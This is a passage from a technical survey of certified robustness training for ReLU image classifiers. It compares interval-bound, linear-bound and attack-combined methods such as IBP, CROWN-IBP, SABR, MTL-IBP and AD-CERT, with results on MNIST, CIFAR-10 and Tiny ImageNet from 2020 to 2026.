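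The amount of smoothing is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. When Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of one small network, a $\sigma$ of $5 \cdot 10^{-5}$ removed a bad local minimum and a $\sigma$ of $5 \cdot 10^{-4}$ left the curve almost flat. Yet training started with a larger $\sigma$, $10^{-3}$, and PGPE worked best with values between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$.

CROWN is still too slow for training the seven-layer network that the strongest methods use. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 63.24% certified accuracy with that network. The best CROWN network trained with RGS reached 59.34%, with about a fourteenth as many weights.

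At large radii, CROWN training still fell short of IBP, even with smoothing. The five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS certified 87.04% on MNIST at 0.3 and 25.25% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against 87.71% and 29.12% for IBP. Training the IBP network further with CROWN and RGS raised IBP's figures to 88.69% and 29.25%, although some of this small gain may come from the additional training.

Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so a network needs strong regularisation to be certifiable at all. IBP, unlike CROWN, supplies this regularisation. Zhang and colleagues conjectured the opposite, mainly from the weight norms of one small network. The evidence for the newer view is also indirect. Balauca and colleagues note that Mao, Balauca and Vechev had already tuned a penalty on the absolute size of the weights for MTL-IBP in *CTBench*, and infer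 that a stronger penalty alone would not make networks certifiable at large radii. They describe IBP's regularising effect as more complex than a limit on weight size.

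## Training with fewer epochs

Total training time is the time per epoch multiplied by the number of epochs. Loss fusion cut the time per epoch to between three and five times that of ordinary training, but the schedules remained long. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs. Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000, and the perturbation radius reached its target only after 900.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, cut training to 160 epochs and got lower verified errors with IBP alone. They attribute the need for long ramp-ups to intervals that are far too wide when training starts and to IBP training then making too many neurons inactive.

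### Why intervals start too wide

In an affine layer with $n$ inputs per neuron, the width of a neuron's interval is the sum of the $n$ incoming widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU then halves the width on average. To see why, take two intervals of width $\Delta$ with centres $c$ and $-c$. Their widths after the ReLU always add up to $\Delta$, and random weights that are symmetric around zero make both centres equally likely. The expected width therefore grows from layer to layer as

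$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta_i) = \frac{n_i}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W_i|\;\mathbb{E}(\Delta_{i-1})$$

Ordinary initialisations give the weights a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the activations stable because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Interval widths are computed by summing with the absolute values of the weights, so nothing cancels and each layer multiplies the widths by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. The table shows this factor for layers of different sizes.

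| Initialisation | 27 inputs | 576 inputs | 1,152 inputs | 32,768 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform (PyTorch default) | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal (Gowal and colleagues) | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, uniform | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The widening factors of successive layers multiply. In a small example network from Shi and colleagues, the last three layers have 576, 576 and 43,264 inputs per neuron. With the PyTorch default, these three layers alone widen the intervals by a factor of about $6 \times 6 \times 52 \approx 1{,}900$.

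Their IBP initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n_i}$$

The average absolute weight is then $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma_i = 2/n_i$, which makes the factor exactly 1.

These weights are much smaller than usual, so the ordinary activations shrink. Each layer multiplies their variance by $\pi/n$. For a layer with 576 inputs, this reduces their standard deviation about 13-fold. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this may harm the early ramp-up, when the radius is small and certified training is close to ordinary training.

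### Inactive neurons and batch normalisation

Inactive neurons are the dead neurons that Lyu and colleagues found in IBP-trained networks. Their output intervals have zero width, so IBP training can lower the loss by producing more inactive neurons and fewer active ones. Shi and colleagues found that shorter ramp-ups made this imbalance worse.

Batch normalisation reduces the number of intervals that lie entirely on the negative side. For each neuron, it subtracts the batch mean, which moves the intervals' centres towards zero, then divides by the standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. In certified training, the mean and standard deviation come from the unperturbed inputs, and the same transformation is applied to the interval limits. Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation after only some layers, or not at all. Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional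 and hidden fully connected layer.

They also tested the two operations separately on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, with the rest of their method in place:

| Batch normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Verified error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 69.91% |
| Subtracting the mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 68.07% |
| Dividing by the standard deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 67.78% |
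| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 65.58% |

Even with both operations, three quarters of the neurons end up inactive.

Batch normalisation also interferes with the new initialisation. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any overall rescaling of the preceding weights, so at the first step it should largely undo the effect of making them smaller. Shi and colleagues nevertheless measured tighter bounds with their initialisation during the first epochs. The logarithm of the ratio of the last layer's bound width to the input's was 11.56 in the first epoch, compared with 16.29 for the default initialisation, and 11.24 compared with 11.90 by the fourth. The early difference may arise because a training step of a given size changes small weights by a larger proportion.

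### Two regularisers for the ramp-up

The initialisation acts only at the start, so Shi and colleagues add two penalties that continue its work during the ramp-up. The first keeps the intervals narrow. With $\bar\Delta_i$ for the average interval width in layer $i$ over the batch, $\bar\Delta_0$ for the input's width and $m$ hidden layers, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\; \tau - \frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\right)$$

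With the tolerance $\tau$ set to 0.5, a layer is penalized only if its intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's.

The second penalty balances active and inactive neurons. Let $c_{i,j}$ be the centre of neuron $j$'s interval in layer $i$, and let

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_{j\ \text{active}} c_{i,j}}{-\sum_{j\ \text{inactive}} c_{i,j}}$$

A second ratio, $\beta_i$, compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. The penalty is

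$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relu}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\max\left(0, \tau - \min\left(\alpha_i, \tfrac{1}{\alpha_i}\right)\right) + \max\left(0, \tau - \min\left(\beta_i, \tfrac{1}{\beta_i}\right)\right)\right]$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, it is zero when both ratios lie between 1/2 and 2. Because $\alpha_i$ adds up centres instead of counting neurons, a few strongly active neurons can balance many weakly inactive ones. This may be why the regularised network still has far more inactive neurons than active ones.

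The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} + \lambda_0\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_{\text{target}}}\right)\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{tightness}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{relu}}\right)$$

The penalties fade out as the radius grows, and the last phase minimises the plain IBP loss. The tightness penalty depends on batch normalisation. Without it, the network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations, which would narrow the margins along with the intervals.

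### Results with short schedules

In the main comparison, IBP, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion and the new method all use the same schedules and batch normalisation after every layer. The table shows IBP-verified errors for the seven-layer convolutional network. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 errors are means over five runs, while the Tiny ImageNet errors come from single runs. The last column gives the lowest verified error from the earlier IBP and CROWN-IBP papers.

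| Dataset and radius | Epochs (ramp-up) | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Shi and colleagues | Earlier result (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 70 (20) | 12.03% | 12.04% | 11.03% | 12.06% (200) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 70 (20) | 69.88% | 71.29% | 68.81% | 66.62% (2,000) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 (80) | 67.01% | 69.67% | 65.58% | 66.62% (2,000) |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 80 (20) | 82.84% | 83.35% | 82.36% | 84.14% (800) |

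The best of the five 160-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 reached 65.03%, which Shi and colleagues report in their abstract. The mean is one point below the earlier result, which came from a single run. Clean error also fell, to 51.72%, compared with 53.80% for IBP and 58.76% for CROWN-IBP. The half-point gain over IBP on Tiny ImageNet is less certain because they did not repeat those runs.

On one GPU, the 160-epoch CIFAR-10 run took 2.4 hours with IBP, 2.6 hours with the new method and 3.0 hours with CROWN-IBP. During the ramp-up, the new method's regularisers added 17% to IBP's time per epoch, and CROWN-IBP's linear bound added 43%. After that, all three methods ran plain IBP. Shi and colleagues estimate that the 2,000-epoch schedule of Xu and colleagues took 58 GPU-hours, about 22 times as long as the new method's run.

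The ramp-up is shorter but still matters. Raising the radius over 20 epochs instead of 80, with a correspondingly shorter final phase, lowered the score on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points.

### Which changes mattered

The ablation adds the components to plain IBP training on CIFAR-10. The figures are mean verified errors over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.42 points.

| Components | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
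|---|---|---|
| No batch normalisation | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Batch normalisation after convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
| Batch normalisation after every layer | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| The same, with IBP initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| The same, with both regularisers but default initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| Everything | 68.81% | 65.58% |

In the 160-epoch runs, more than half of the improvement comes from adding batch normalisation to the hidden fully connected layer. This layer has by far the most inputs per neuron, so its intervals widen the most under the default initialisation. The new initialisation doesn't help by itself in the longer runs, but it improves the result by 0.8 points when combined with the regularisers.

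The network in the second row has the same arrangement of batch normalisation as that of Xu and colleagues, whose IBP baseline reached 69.56% after 2,000 epochs. Plain IBP did as well here after 160 epochs. Other training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that IBP gained little from the long schedule on this network, even without the new techniques.

### What remains for the linear bound

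CROWN-IBP was meant mainly to keep early training stable while the interval bounds were loose. On CIFAR-10, its advantage over plain IBP reversed under the short schedules. With the same batch normalisation, it did 1.4 points worse than IBP when trained for 70 epochs and 2.7 points worse when trained for 160.

Loss fusion explains part of this. Shi and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP needs more epochs to do well with fusion. In their 160-epoch CIFAR-10 runs at 8/255, its verified error was 66.93% without fusion and 68.8% with it. Before they added batch normalisation, the errors were 68.02% and 76.11%. At 2/255, when training kept the linear bound to the end, the errors were 43.61% without fusion and 60.44% with it. These results are consistent with the fused bound being loose when the interval bounds on the margins are wide.

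Adding the new initialisation and regularisers to CROWN-IBP made no significant difference. Shi and colleagues suggest that the linear bound is tight early on and, unlike IBP, has no relaxation error at active neurons, so training is less likely to make neurons inactive. The linear bound and the new techniques therefore seem to solve much the same problem, and the new techniques take less time.

At 2/255, however, the linear bound improves the final result as well as stabilising the ramp-up. Without fusion, it reached a certified error of 43.61%, compared with 47.15% for the improved IBP training. It also did better at small radii after later tuning, even with fusion. In *CTBench*, where both methods use the new initialisation, regularisers and batch normalisation, Mao and colleagues report certified accuracies of 57.11% for CROWN-IBP and 55.99% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 22.14% and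 19.82% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.28% against 32.59%.

### SingleProp: one extra forward pass

*Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2021) reduces the time per step instead. When the training loss includes the clean loss, IBP needs three forward passes, one each for the clean activations, interval centres and interval radii. SingleProp uses the clean activations as the centres, so it needs only two.

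Let $z$ be a neuron's clean input and $v$ the estimated radius around it, which starts at $\epsilon$ in the input layer. In the simpler of two versions, the radius after the ReLU is

$$q = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } z - v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z + v < 0 \\ \tfrac{1}{2}(z + v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the next affine layer turns it into $|W|q$, as in IBP. At the output, SingleProp lowers the correct logit by its radius, raises the others by theirs, and penalises the resulting increase in the loss. The second version approximates Fast-Lin's parallel lines instead.

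SingleProp's estimate is not a valid bound. Suppose a neuron has clean input 0.4 and radius 0.5, so its input ranges from −0.1 to 0.9 and its output from 0 to 0.9. SingleProp computes the correct output radius, 0.45, but centres it on the clean output of 0.4 instead of 0.45. The estimated range is −0.05 to 0.85, which misses outputs above 0.85. A low training loss therefore doesn't certify a training example, whereas with IBP it does. Boopathy and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because any method needs a separate verifier for unseen inputs. They also found that the clean values were very close to the true centres, but they measured this after training.

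The table shows certified accuracy with IBP as the verifier, and training time per epoch.

| Network and radius | IBP | SingleProp | IBP, time | SingleProp, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST small, 0.3 | 84.82% | 82.93% | 6.3 s | 4.0 s |
| MNIST medium, 0.3 | 88.63% | 86.05% | 15.0 s | 7.1 s |
| MNIST wide, 0.3 | 89.35% | 87.59% | 87.7 s | 53.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 small, 8/255 | 25.99% | 24.51% | 14.8 s | 7.2 s |
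| CIFAR-10 large, 8/255 | 25.68% | 21.94% | 43.7 s | 21.6 s |

Based on the number of passes, the speed-up should be a factor of 1.5, so the larger speed-ups must have another cause. For the medium MNIST network, the paper's appendix gives times of 8.9 and 5.8 seconds, a ratio close to 1.5.

SingleProp certified fewer images than IBP in every row. It was also less consistent on the small MNIST network, where five runs averaged 80.65% with a standard deviation of 2.36 points, compared with 84.00% and 0.62 points for IBP. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 350 epochs because Boopathy and colleagues did not have the resources for 3,200. Shi and colleagues certified about 34% at the same radius in 160 epochs, on a different network, so shortening the schedule saved much more training time than SingleProp did, without SingleProp's loss of accuracy.

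### Standard practice in 2026

The initialisation, regularisation and batch normalisation of Shi and colleagues became part of ordinary IBP training. According to Mao and colleagues, every IBP-based method in *CTBench* uses all three, including the methods that combine IBP with attacks. The benchmark does not include SingleProp. Kaulen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that all state-of-the-art methods still use the regularisation, and they tune its weight and the ramp-up length for each method.

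Batch normalisation is easy to implement incorrectly. Mao and colleagues found code that split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part with its own statistics, which loses the benefit of a large batch. Other code used the current batch's statistics for the clean loss but running averages for the robust loss, so the two losses were computed for slightly different networks. *CTBench* computes the statistics once per full batch from the clean inputs and uses them for the clean loss, the attack and the bounds.

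## Combining bounds with adversarial attacks, and where the 2020 methods stand in 2026

IBP and CROWN-IBP minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training minimises a lower bound. The ReLU networks with the highest certified accuracy in 2026 are trained on a loss between these two bounds. A low value of this loss does not certify robustness on the training images, so these methods depend on a strong verifier after training.

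### COLT: attacks inside a relaxed layer

*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training) at the same conference as CROWN-IBP. COLT's attack searches the relaxed region of a hidden layer for a point that makes verification fail, whether or not a real input can produce that point, while an ordinary attack searches for an input that the network misclassifies.

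Training proceeds in stages. The first is ordinary adversarial training. COLT then freezes the first layer and computes, for each image, a region that contains every output the layer can produce within the perturbation radius. It searches this region for the point with the highest loss, trains the later layers on that point, freezes the next layer, and repeats. If $C_k(x)$ is the region after $k$ frozen layers and $g_k$ is the rest of the network, stage $k$ aims at

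$$\min_{\theta_{k+1},\dots,\theta_L} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{h \in C_k(x)} L(g_k(h), y)\right]$$

The regions are DeepZ zonotopes, so the attack can take gradient steps on the noise symbols and clip them to their range.

In the two-neuron example with margin $2.5 - y$, the relaxation allows both neurons to output 1.5. No input produces these outputs, but they make the margin negative. COLT would train the later layers to classify this point correctly too.

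The exact maximum of the loss over $C_k(x)$ would be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because the region contains every reachable point. PGD may miss this maximum, so the loss that COLT minimises is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Because the earlier layers are frozen, the gradient of this loss never passes through the relaxation, so it is unaffected by the jumps that cause problems with tight relaxations. However, if a frozen layer makes the region unnecessarily wide, later stages cannot correct it.

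On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% clean accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy. Balunovic and Vechev compare this with the best concurrent result, 71.5% and 54.0%, which matches CROWN-IBP's published figures. Part of the 6.5-point gain in certified accuracy may come from the verifier, since Zhang and colleagues certified their network with the CROWN-IBP bound alone. Certifying the 10,000 test images with COLT's code can take several days, according to its repository.

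COLT's advantage disappears at larger radii. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, list COLT at 51.7% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where CROWN-IBP had certified 33.06%. On MNIST at 0.3, COLT certified 85.7% and CROWN-IBP 92.98%. Jovanović and colleagues found the same dependence on the radius when they trained with DeepZ directly.

### SABR: interval bounds on a smaller box

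Müller and colleagues went back to interval bounds, which are easy to optimise, but applied them to only a small part of the allowed inputs. Their method, SABR (small adversarial bounding regions), first runs a PGD attack to find a bad input $x^*$. It then places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that input, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the small box would stick out of the original one, SABR shifts its centre inwards. The centre is therefore

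$$x' = \text{the point of } B_{(1-\lambda)\epsilon}(x) \text{ nearest to } x^*$$

and the loss is the ordinary IBP loss on the small box:

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L\big(-\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}(B_{\lambda\epsilon}(x')),\, y\big)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is IBP training, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

The one-input network from the first section makes the difference concrete. Its margin equals $x$ for positive inputs, and IBP bounds the margin by $0.5 - 3\epsilon$ around $x = 0.5$. The worst input is $0.5 - \epsilon$. If the attack finds it, SABR's margin bound is

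$$0.5 - \epsilon - 2\lambda\epsilon$$

For $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$ this is 0.02, close to the true minimum of 0.1, while IBP gives −0.7. However, if the attack had stopped at $x = 0.3$, SABR would have returned 0.18, which is above the true minimum, so the loss would understate the worst case.

Shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. The rule that a ReLU halves the average width holds only if the interval centres are spread evenly around zero. Müller and colleagues note that trained networks have more inactive neurons than active ones, and prove that when the centres tend to be negative, the average output width grows faster than linearly with the input width. The ReLU maps a narrow interval around a negative centre to zero, but a wide one extends above zero, and its positive part passes through. In their trained networks, the growth looked exponential.

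SABR networks activate about the same share of neurons on clean images as adversarially trained networks, but far fewer of their neurons are unstable under perturbation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 26.2% of neurons were active on a clean image with IBP training, 35.9% with SABR and 36.5% with PGD training. Over the whole perturbation box, interval bounds left 1.2% of neurons unstable with IBP, 3.7% with SABR and 65.5% with PGD.

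At 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, better than COLT on both. At 8/255, it was the first of these combined methods to match IBP. Its certified accuracy of 35.13% was only 0.16 points above the IBP result of Shi and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was 3.4 points higher.

### TAPS and MTL-IBP

TAPS, which appeared in 2023, divides the network by depth. IBP computes a box for the output of the first part, and PGD then searches this box for points that the second part misclassifies. As Mao and colleagues describe it in *CTBench*, TAPS runs a separate attack against each rival class. If $[l, u]$ is the box at the split, the loss is

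$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = L(-\hat{m}, y), \qquad \hat{m}_j = \text{lowest } m_j(h) \text{ that PGD finds for } h \in [l, u]$$

In TAPS, IBP on the first part of the network overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD on the second part underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. Like COLT, TAPS runs its attack at a hidden layer, but it searches within a box there and trains both parts together. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small input box.

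De Palma and colleagues found in 2024 that a simpler combination works at least as well. Their MTL-IBP adds an attack loss and an IBP loss with a fixed weight $\alpha$:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y) + \alpha\,L(-\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}, y)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the input that PGD finds. The true worst-case loss lies between the two terms, so for every image some value of $\alpha$ gives exactly that loss. That value differs between images, but training uses the same $\alpha$ for all of them. In the one-input example with $\epsilon = 0.4$, the true worst-case loss is 0.64 and the IBP loss is 1.10. SABR with $\lambda = 0.1$ gives 0.68, and MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives 0.69.

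On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both methods need a further change that moves them closer to adversarial training. SABR shrinks the interval after every ReLU by a constant factor. MTL-IBP runs its attack over a radius larger than the target radius, so the first term of its loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss at the target radius.

Gowal and colleagues had also added a PGD loss to IBP training for their published 8/255 network. Later methods differed mainly in giving the interval bound less weight and using more powerful verifiers.

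### The proof depends on the verifier

Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of $\lambda$ values and certified each with IBP, DeepPoly and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. For networks trained with $\lambda = 1$, the three verifiers gave almost the same result. As $\lambda$ fell, IBP soon certified much less. MN-BaB's certified accuracy first rose, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when $\lambda$ was very small.

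Kaulen and colleagues measured the gap by retraining CIFAR-10 networks with the settings from the original papers and certifying them with CROWN, without branching. The table shows the results at 2/255. No verifier can certify an error lower than the error under attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified by CROWN | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
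| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |

With this verifier, the two older methods certify more images than the newer ones. Branch and bound reverses the ranking, certifying 62.84% of images for the original SABR network and 63.24% for the original MTL-IBP network. At 8/255, CROWN alone certified 34.47% of images for the retrained SABR network, close to the 35.13% that MN-BaB certified for the original, so there is no such reversal for SABR.

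The additional proofs take a lot of computation. In Kaulen and colleagues' later experiments at 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN averaged 52 seconds per image on SABR networks, 47 on MTL-IBP, 27 on CROWN-IBP and 7 on IBP, using one H100 GPU. They suggest that the field should concentrate on networks that are quick to verify. They also found that a limit of 100 seconds per image, instead of 1,000, was enough to identify the best CIFAR-10 settings.

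### Retuning every method under one protocol

To compare the methods fairly in *CTBench*, Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network with each one and certified the results with MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. They also tuned a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, because networks trained with the published settings often overfitted.

Retuning raised most certified accuracies by about as much as the gains claimed for new methods. On MNIST at 0.3, the published results implied that the best newer methods reduced IBP's certified error by about 8%. After retuning, the reduction was about 2.5%.

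The benefit of adding attacks now depended clearly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP certified 64.41% and STAPS 64.21%, about seven points more than CROWN-IBP and eight more than IBP. At 8/255, IBP and the four combined methods certified between 35.11% and 35.41%, and only CROWN-IBP was clearly behind. MTL-IBP still had higher clean accuracy than IBP, at 54.28% compared with 48.51%.

Tiny ImageNet is an exception to the newer methods' advantage at small radii. At a radius of 1/255, CROWN-IBP certified more images than SABR (20.96%) or TAPS (21.58%), and only MTL-IBP (27.73%) was far ahead of it.

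*CTBench* also measures how tight each trained network's interval bounds are. At the small radii, the networks with the loosest interval bounds had the highest certified accuracy, but at the large radii, tightness and certified accuracy had no clear relationship. This fits Balauca and colleagues' suggestion that a network needs strong regularisation at large radii.

Adding attacks does not always leave more neurons active. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP networks had fewer active neurons than IBP networks but higher clean and certified accuracy. Inactive neurons are therefore not harmful in themselves, contrary to what earlier work suggested.

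The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At a radius of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 MNIST test images were certified for none of six networks trained with different methods. If the failures were independent, we would expect close to zero such images. Some images seem hard for every method, which may partly explain why the scores are so close.

A stronger verifier could not add much to these results. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network's accuracy under attack was 67.69%, 3.3 points above its certified accuracy. At 8/255, the gap was 0.6 points. Purely adversarial training gave 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255, but MN-BaB could not certify that network on any of the first ten images.

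### Whole trade-off curves

*CTBench* still compares one network per method, chosen largely for its certified accuracy, so a method can look worse only because it was tuned for a different balance between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

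For each method and dataset, the study ran three searches of 100 training runs each. The searches tuned the learning rate, schedule, training radius and each method's own weights, using quick-to-compute incomplete bounds to score the networks. α,β-CROWN then certified networks from the resulting Pareto front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CROWN-IBP ran without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because this generally gave better results.

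The table gives clean / certified accuracy at the two ends of each front. The first entry in each cell is the network with the highest clean accuracy, and the second is the network with the highest certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29%; 69.18 / 55.99% | 62.20 / 28.33%; 50.98 / 35.35% | 34.24 / 20.79%; 31.92 / 21.82% |
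| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13%; 76.33 / 60.94% | 61.43 / 28.72%; 49.73 / 34.78% | 32.38 / 20.71%; 30.82 / 22.20% |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03%; 79.90 / 64.49% | 59.12 / 28.68%; 54.93 / 34.96% | 42.27 / 23.13%; 40.61 / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82%; 79.10 / 64.61% | 58.82 / 32.55%; 51.87 / 35.74% | 39.80 / 30.45%; 39.75 / 30.67% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined front of all four methods. SABR has the highest clean accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but by only 0.12 points, and repeated runs had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. CROWN-IBP is third, 3.7 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and clearly ahead of IBP.

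CROWN-IBP also improved more than any other method at this radius. Its best certified accuracy was 60.94%, compared with 57.11% in *CTBench* and 53.97% in the original paper, and its clean accuracy was nearly nine points higher than in *CTBench*. Dropping loss fusion probably explains part of the improvement, because fusion had hurt results considerably at 2/255 in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Kaulen and colleagues also credit the gradual shift from the clean to the verified loss, which later work had abandoned.

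On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the differences are small. IBP and CROWN-IBP give the best networks at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. For every CROWN-IBP network that Kaulen and colleagues list in detail, except the one with 61.43% clean accuracy, a listed network from another method has higher clean and certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's clean-accuracy advantage over IBP also shrinks. At a certified accuracy of about 35%, MTL-IBP reaches 54.18% clean accuracy and IBP reaches 52.59%.

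On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the combined front again consists of SABR and MTL-IBP networks. CROWN-IBP is 8.5 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy and no longer clearly better than IBP. CROWN-IBP led SABR in *CTBench* but now trails it by more than six points, so its earlier lead mostly reflected SABR's tuning.

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP contribute, with very similar results, and CROWN-IBP does not. IBP has the best certified accuracy listed, 94.00%. Verification was limited to 300 seconds per image.

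Zhang and colleagues chose, without tuning, to keep the linear bound until the end of training only at 2/255, and the searches support that choice. The listed CROWN-IBP networks ended with a weight $\beta$ on the linear bound of between 0.87 and 1 at 2/255, and of between 0 and 0.06 at 8/255, which is almost pure IBP training.

The newer methods show a similar dependence. At 2/255, the listed MTL-IBP networks were trained with an IBP loss weight of 0.001 to 0.002, and SABR's ratio of small-box radius to training radius was at most 0.03. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP weight was between 0.22 and 0.5, and the SABR ratio was between 0.31 and 0.5. The search capped both parameters at 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy was at that limit. A wider search might therefore have improved these methods at 8/255.

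CROWN-IBP has also lost its advantage in training time. Without fusion, its search at 2/255 took 318 GPU-hours, compared with 237 for MTL-IBP, 227 for SABR and 96 for IBP. Running a few attack steps and computing an interval bound takes less time than propagating one row of coefficients per class.

All of these accuracies are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of choosing settings on the test set. When they chose settings on a validation set instead, every method's front at 2/255 was worse throughout. Some of that loss may come from having fewer training images, since they held out a fifth for validation.

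### AD-CERT: learning from an adversarially trained network

The most recent method in this line dates from June 2026. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the IBP term of MTL-IBP but replace the attack loss. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" network adversarially. A "student" with the same architecture then learns to give the attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one:

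$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L(-\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}}, y)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The attack targets the student, and the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The gradient of the first term with respect to the student's outputs is the same as in adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. These labels set a finite target for the margin between classes, whereas with ordinary labels a larger margin always lowers the loss. For example, if the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 10% to another, the best margin between them is $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the objective smoother, but their main evidence is the resulting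 accuracy.

With α,β-CROWN as the verifier, AD-CERT reached certified accuracies of 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Melis and colleagues describe these as the best results for ReLU networks, but they compare mostly with *CTBench*. AD-CERT's lead over the networks of Kaulen and colleagues is 0.47 points at 2/255 and 0.10 points at 8/255, too small to be certain without repeated runs. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and nearly the same clean accuracy, and one SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures.

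Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, an earlier method in which the student copies the teacher's hidden features. In their runs at 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.20% and CC-DIST reached 59.80%. Both methods used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap. The published certified accuracy for CC-DIST is 64.60%, with a clean accuracy of 81.55%, more than two points above AD-CERT's.

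Certified training still lowers clean accuracy most at 8/255, where the teacher had 73.55% and the student 53.69%. On Tiny ImageNet, the loss was less than seven points.

### Published results from 2020 to 2026

The table gives clean / certified accuracy with the year of each result. The 2025 rows come from *CTBench*. The 2026 rows for CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP show the networks from Kaulen and colleagues with the highest certified accuracy.

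| Year and method | Verifier | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP bound at 2/255, IBP at 8/255 | 71.52 / 53.97% | 45.98 / 33.06% | not reported |
| 2020, COLT | COLT's own | 78.4 / 60.5% | 51.7 / 27.5% | not reported |
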